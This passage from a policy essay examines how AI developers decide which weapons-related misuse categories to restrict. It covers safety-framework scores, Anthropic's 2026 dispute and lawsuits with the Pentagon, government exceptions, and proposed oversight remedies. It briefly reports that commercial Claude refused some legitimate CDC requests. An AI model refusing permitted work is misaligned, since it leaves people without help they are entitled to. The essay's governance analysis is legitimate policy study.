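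Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, go to the board, and a senior manager called the Responsible Scaling Officer looks after the policy. The rules on conventional weapons are in Anthropic's usage policy, which has a less formal procedure. In that policy, Anthropic commits to updating the rules as risks change or as it learns of unanticipated ones. The usage policy assigns enforcement to the Safeguards Team, but it doesn't identify who decides what to add or set a date for the next review.

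At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the company's plans when a model approaches one of its thresholds. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Two well-informed companies made opposite decisions about much the same danger, which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on who decides.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some of their reasons. OpenAI has published its five criteria, and Anthropic has described its misuse cases and drone tests. Google DeepMind explains that it identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capability each would require. None appears to publish a list of hazards that staff proposed and managers rejected, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI considered drone swarms and rejected them or never discussed them.

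### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the written safety commitments of 12 developers. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each developer's framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

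Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The median for risk identification, the part that matters most for new categories, was 16 per cent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 47 per cent. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on a few dangers chosen in advance. Developers with such frameworks have no regular occasion to consider adding other technologies, such as drone swarms.

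Readers should treat these scores with some caution. SaferAI took its benchmark from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring, so the companies were partly marked on how closely their frameworks matched the group's own proposal. The researchers counted written commitments, and a developer may do more than it writes down. They also scored only safety frameworks, which left out rules published elsewhere, such as those on arming drones in Anthropic's usage policy. The finding about unknown risks is still hard to dismiss, because a company could easily write a promise to look for them.

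### Conflicts of interest

A developer that opens a drone category may lose robotics customers to a rival that doesn't. It may also have military business in the same field. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an intimate relationship between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using records that The Intercept sued to obtain. If OpenAI had to define swarm misuse, its military trial of voice control for drone swarms would give it an obvious reason to choose a definition that excluded the trial.

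Incentives can also lead developers to open too many categories. A specialist hired to study a hazard has a career interest in finding it serious, and a company that warns its model could help build missiles is also promoting the model as capable.

Few developers have anyone whose job is to resist these pressures. In the SaferAI study of 12 developers, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 75 per cent. Seven of the developers scored zero on internal audit.

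### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer that explicitly prohibits a military use can also anger a government that wants to buy its models, as happened to Anthropic in 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's usage policy was looser than the public's. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

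In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* added that, as far as the company knew, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

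On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the law reserves for the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. He also made an almost opposite threat, to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close here".

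The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation while the case continued |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Ruled for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

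The California judge found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticism, and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The judges in Washington were more reluctant to intervene. They refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

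The September ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. Two weeks earlier, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) had reported that the move was well advanced. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

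Other developers have seen that naming a limit can cost a company business, whatever the courts decide. Anthropic estimated in its court filings that contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars were at risk. A company with military customers may now prefer to keep its rules on autonomous weapons vague.

### The Pentagon's case for deciding itself

The Pentagon's main argument is about accountability. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts can restrain a president who breaks the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

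Limits set by suppliers can also be impractical. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. But an officer in the middle of an operation has little time to wait for a supplier to answer. If a dozen suppliers each set their own limits, commanders would have to plan around all of them.

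The Pentagon's third argument is about trust. The California judge found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the department tests each new model before using it. But Anthropic designs the model before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, he and another judge had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

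The Pentagon denies wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the two limits would have barely restricted it, though the Pentagon could fairly reply that it objects to a supplier setting any limit.

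Anthropic's best answer is about reliability. An aircraft manufacturer knows the speed at which a wing may fail, and an air force that ignores that limit takes a foolish risk. But a manufacturer usually gives a warning and leaves the decision to the pilot, whereas Anthropic's contract prohibited the use outright.

The Pentagon has a strong claim to decide how its own forces fight. That claim doesn't extend to what a model should do for a stranger who wants to arm a drone, and the Pentagon hasn't argued that it does. In June, Michael himself said AI companies have a responsibility to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was talking about cyber weapons, but the same reasoning covers software for drone swarms. A developer can restrict such software for the public and still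 negotiate separate terms with an army.

### Exceptions for governments and for rivals

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor its usage restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers. Anthropic must first judge that the contract and the remaining safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. The clause doesn't specify which governments qualify or require Anthropic to publish what it has allowed.

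Some flexibility of this kind is necessary because armies have lawful reasons to design weapons, as public health agencies do to study dangerous microbes. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged more suitable access. But exceptions make the public policy less informative. A reader would conclude that Anthropic forbids offensive cyber operations, but its Pentagon terms permitted them. The company could publish which categories it has relaxed, and for what types of agency, without revealing any operation. The people who approve an exception should not be the ones who sell the contract.

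OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Refusals achieve little once a rival offers the same help, but several companies could lower their safeguards in response to one another. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's requirement of a public announcement helps, but OpenAI still judges whether the other conditions are met, and it has the most to gain from lowering its safeguards. A measured comparison, like the one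 Anthropic made between its models and Kimi K3, would give outsiders something to check.

### Seven remedies

Critics and officials have proposed several ways to make these decisions less dependent on one company's judgement.

| Remedy | Who proposes or uses it | What it would fix |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Stelling and colleagues, who call for independent oversight | Developers judging their own case |
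| Shared incident reports | The White House, for cybersecurity | Each developer seeing only its own customers |
| Industry bodies | The UN's disarmament research institute | Companies using different definitions |
| Legal duty to look for new risks | The European Union, in its code of practice | Lists that never grow |
| Fixed review dates | Safety engineers, and US law on select agents | Categories that nobody revisits |
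| Temporary categories | The US Commerce Department, for exports | Reluctance to open a category that might become permanent |
| Published reasons for removal | Stelling and colleagues, who want changes justified | Safeguards that weaken without explanation |

Some of the best evidence here supports outside evaluation, though it comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI developers usually choose their own evaluators, so the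 lesson about who chooses and pays probably applies to them too. But it is much harder to measure whether a category is missing than to measure emissions, and evaluators would need permission to raise hazards that the developer hadn't asked about.

Aviation is the usual model for shared incident reports. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, who receive some protection from penalties in return. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft and training have also improved, and nobody can say exactly how much the reports contributed. An executive order in June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. Nothing similar appears to exist for conventional weapons, so a developer that finds a swarm project must decide for itself whom to tell.

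In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, written for the UN institute UNIDIR, Khotcholava (2026) argues that governments need a shared framework for how industry should behave, because companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before anyone uses it. Companies that make DNA to order have tried something similar. Since 2009, an industry consortium has had its members screen orders for dangerous sequences, and its rules became a reference for government guidance. But membership is voluntary, and in a 2024 test by MIT researchers, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. An industry body can agree on a definition of swarm misuse fairly quickly, but someone still has to test whether its members apply it.

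The EU's legal duty is too new to have a track record. The SaferAI scores are a useful baseline, because researchers could repeat the scoring to see whether commitments to look for unknown risks have improved. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising less.

A fixed review date makes a developer look at a category again, but the review will achieve little unless someone has to argue for closing the category. Safety engineers have used regular review for decades. British nuclear operators have had to prepare safety cases since 1965, and engineers are meant to keep a safety case up to date from the first design until the system is retired (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticises AI developers for concentrating on release. It also describes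 "paper safety", in which a review only confirms what everyone already believes. *Brucella*, for example, stayed on the American select agent list for years despite regular reviews and researchers' complaints.

Temporary categories create more pressure, since they end if nobody acts. The evidence that they work is thin, because officials twice renewed the American control on image software.

The Anthropic litigation offers some evidence that published reasons make a decision easier to review. The law used in the California case requires the defence secretary to state in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Pentagon's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after two of the three actions it was meant to justify, and nothing in the record showed which milder measures the department had considered. The judge could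 identify these gaps because the department had to produce its reasons. Reviewers may still reach different conclusions when reasons are written down, as the appeals court's ruling under the other law shows. No comparable reviewer can make an AI developer explain why it closed a category.

These remedies would do more good if developers made categories easier to open than to close. A developer that opens a bad category soon hears from angry customers, as Anthropic did from biologists. If it closes a good one, it may learn of the mistake only after an attack, or never, because it has switched off the detector that would have shown the misuse. A specialist with a credible case should therefore be able to open a temporary category without the board's approval. Closing an established category should require recent test results, published reasons and the agreement of someone who doesn't answer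 to the sales or product teams.
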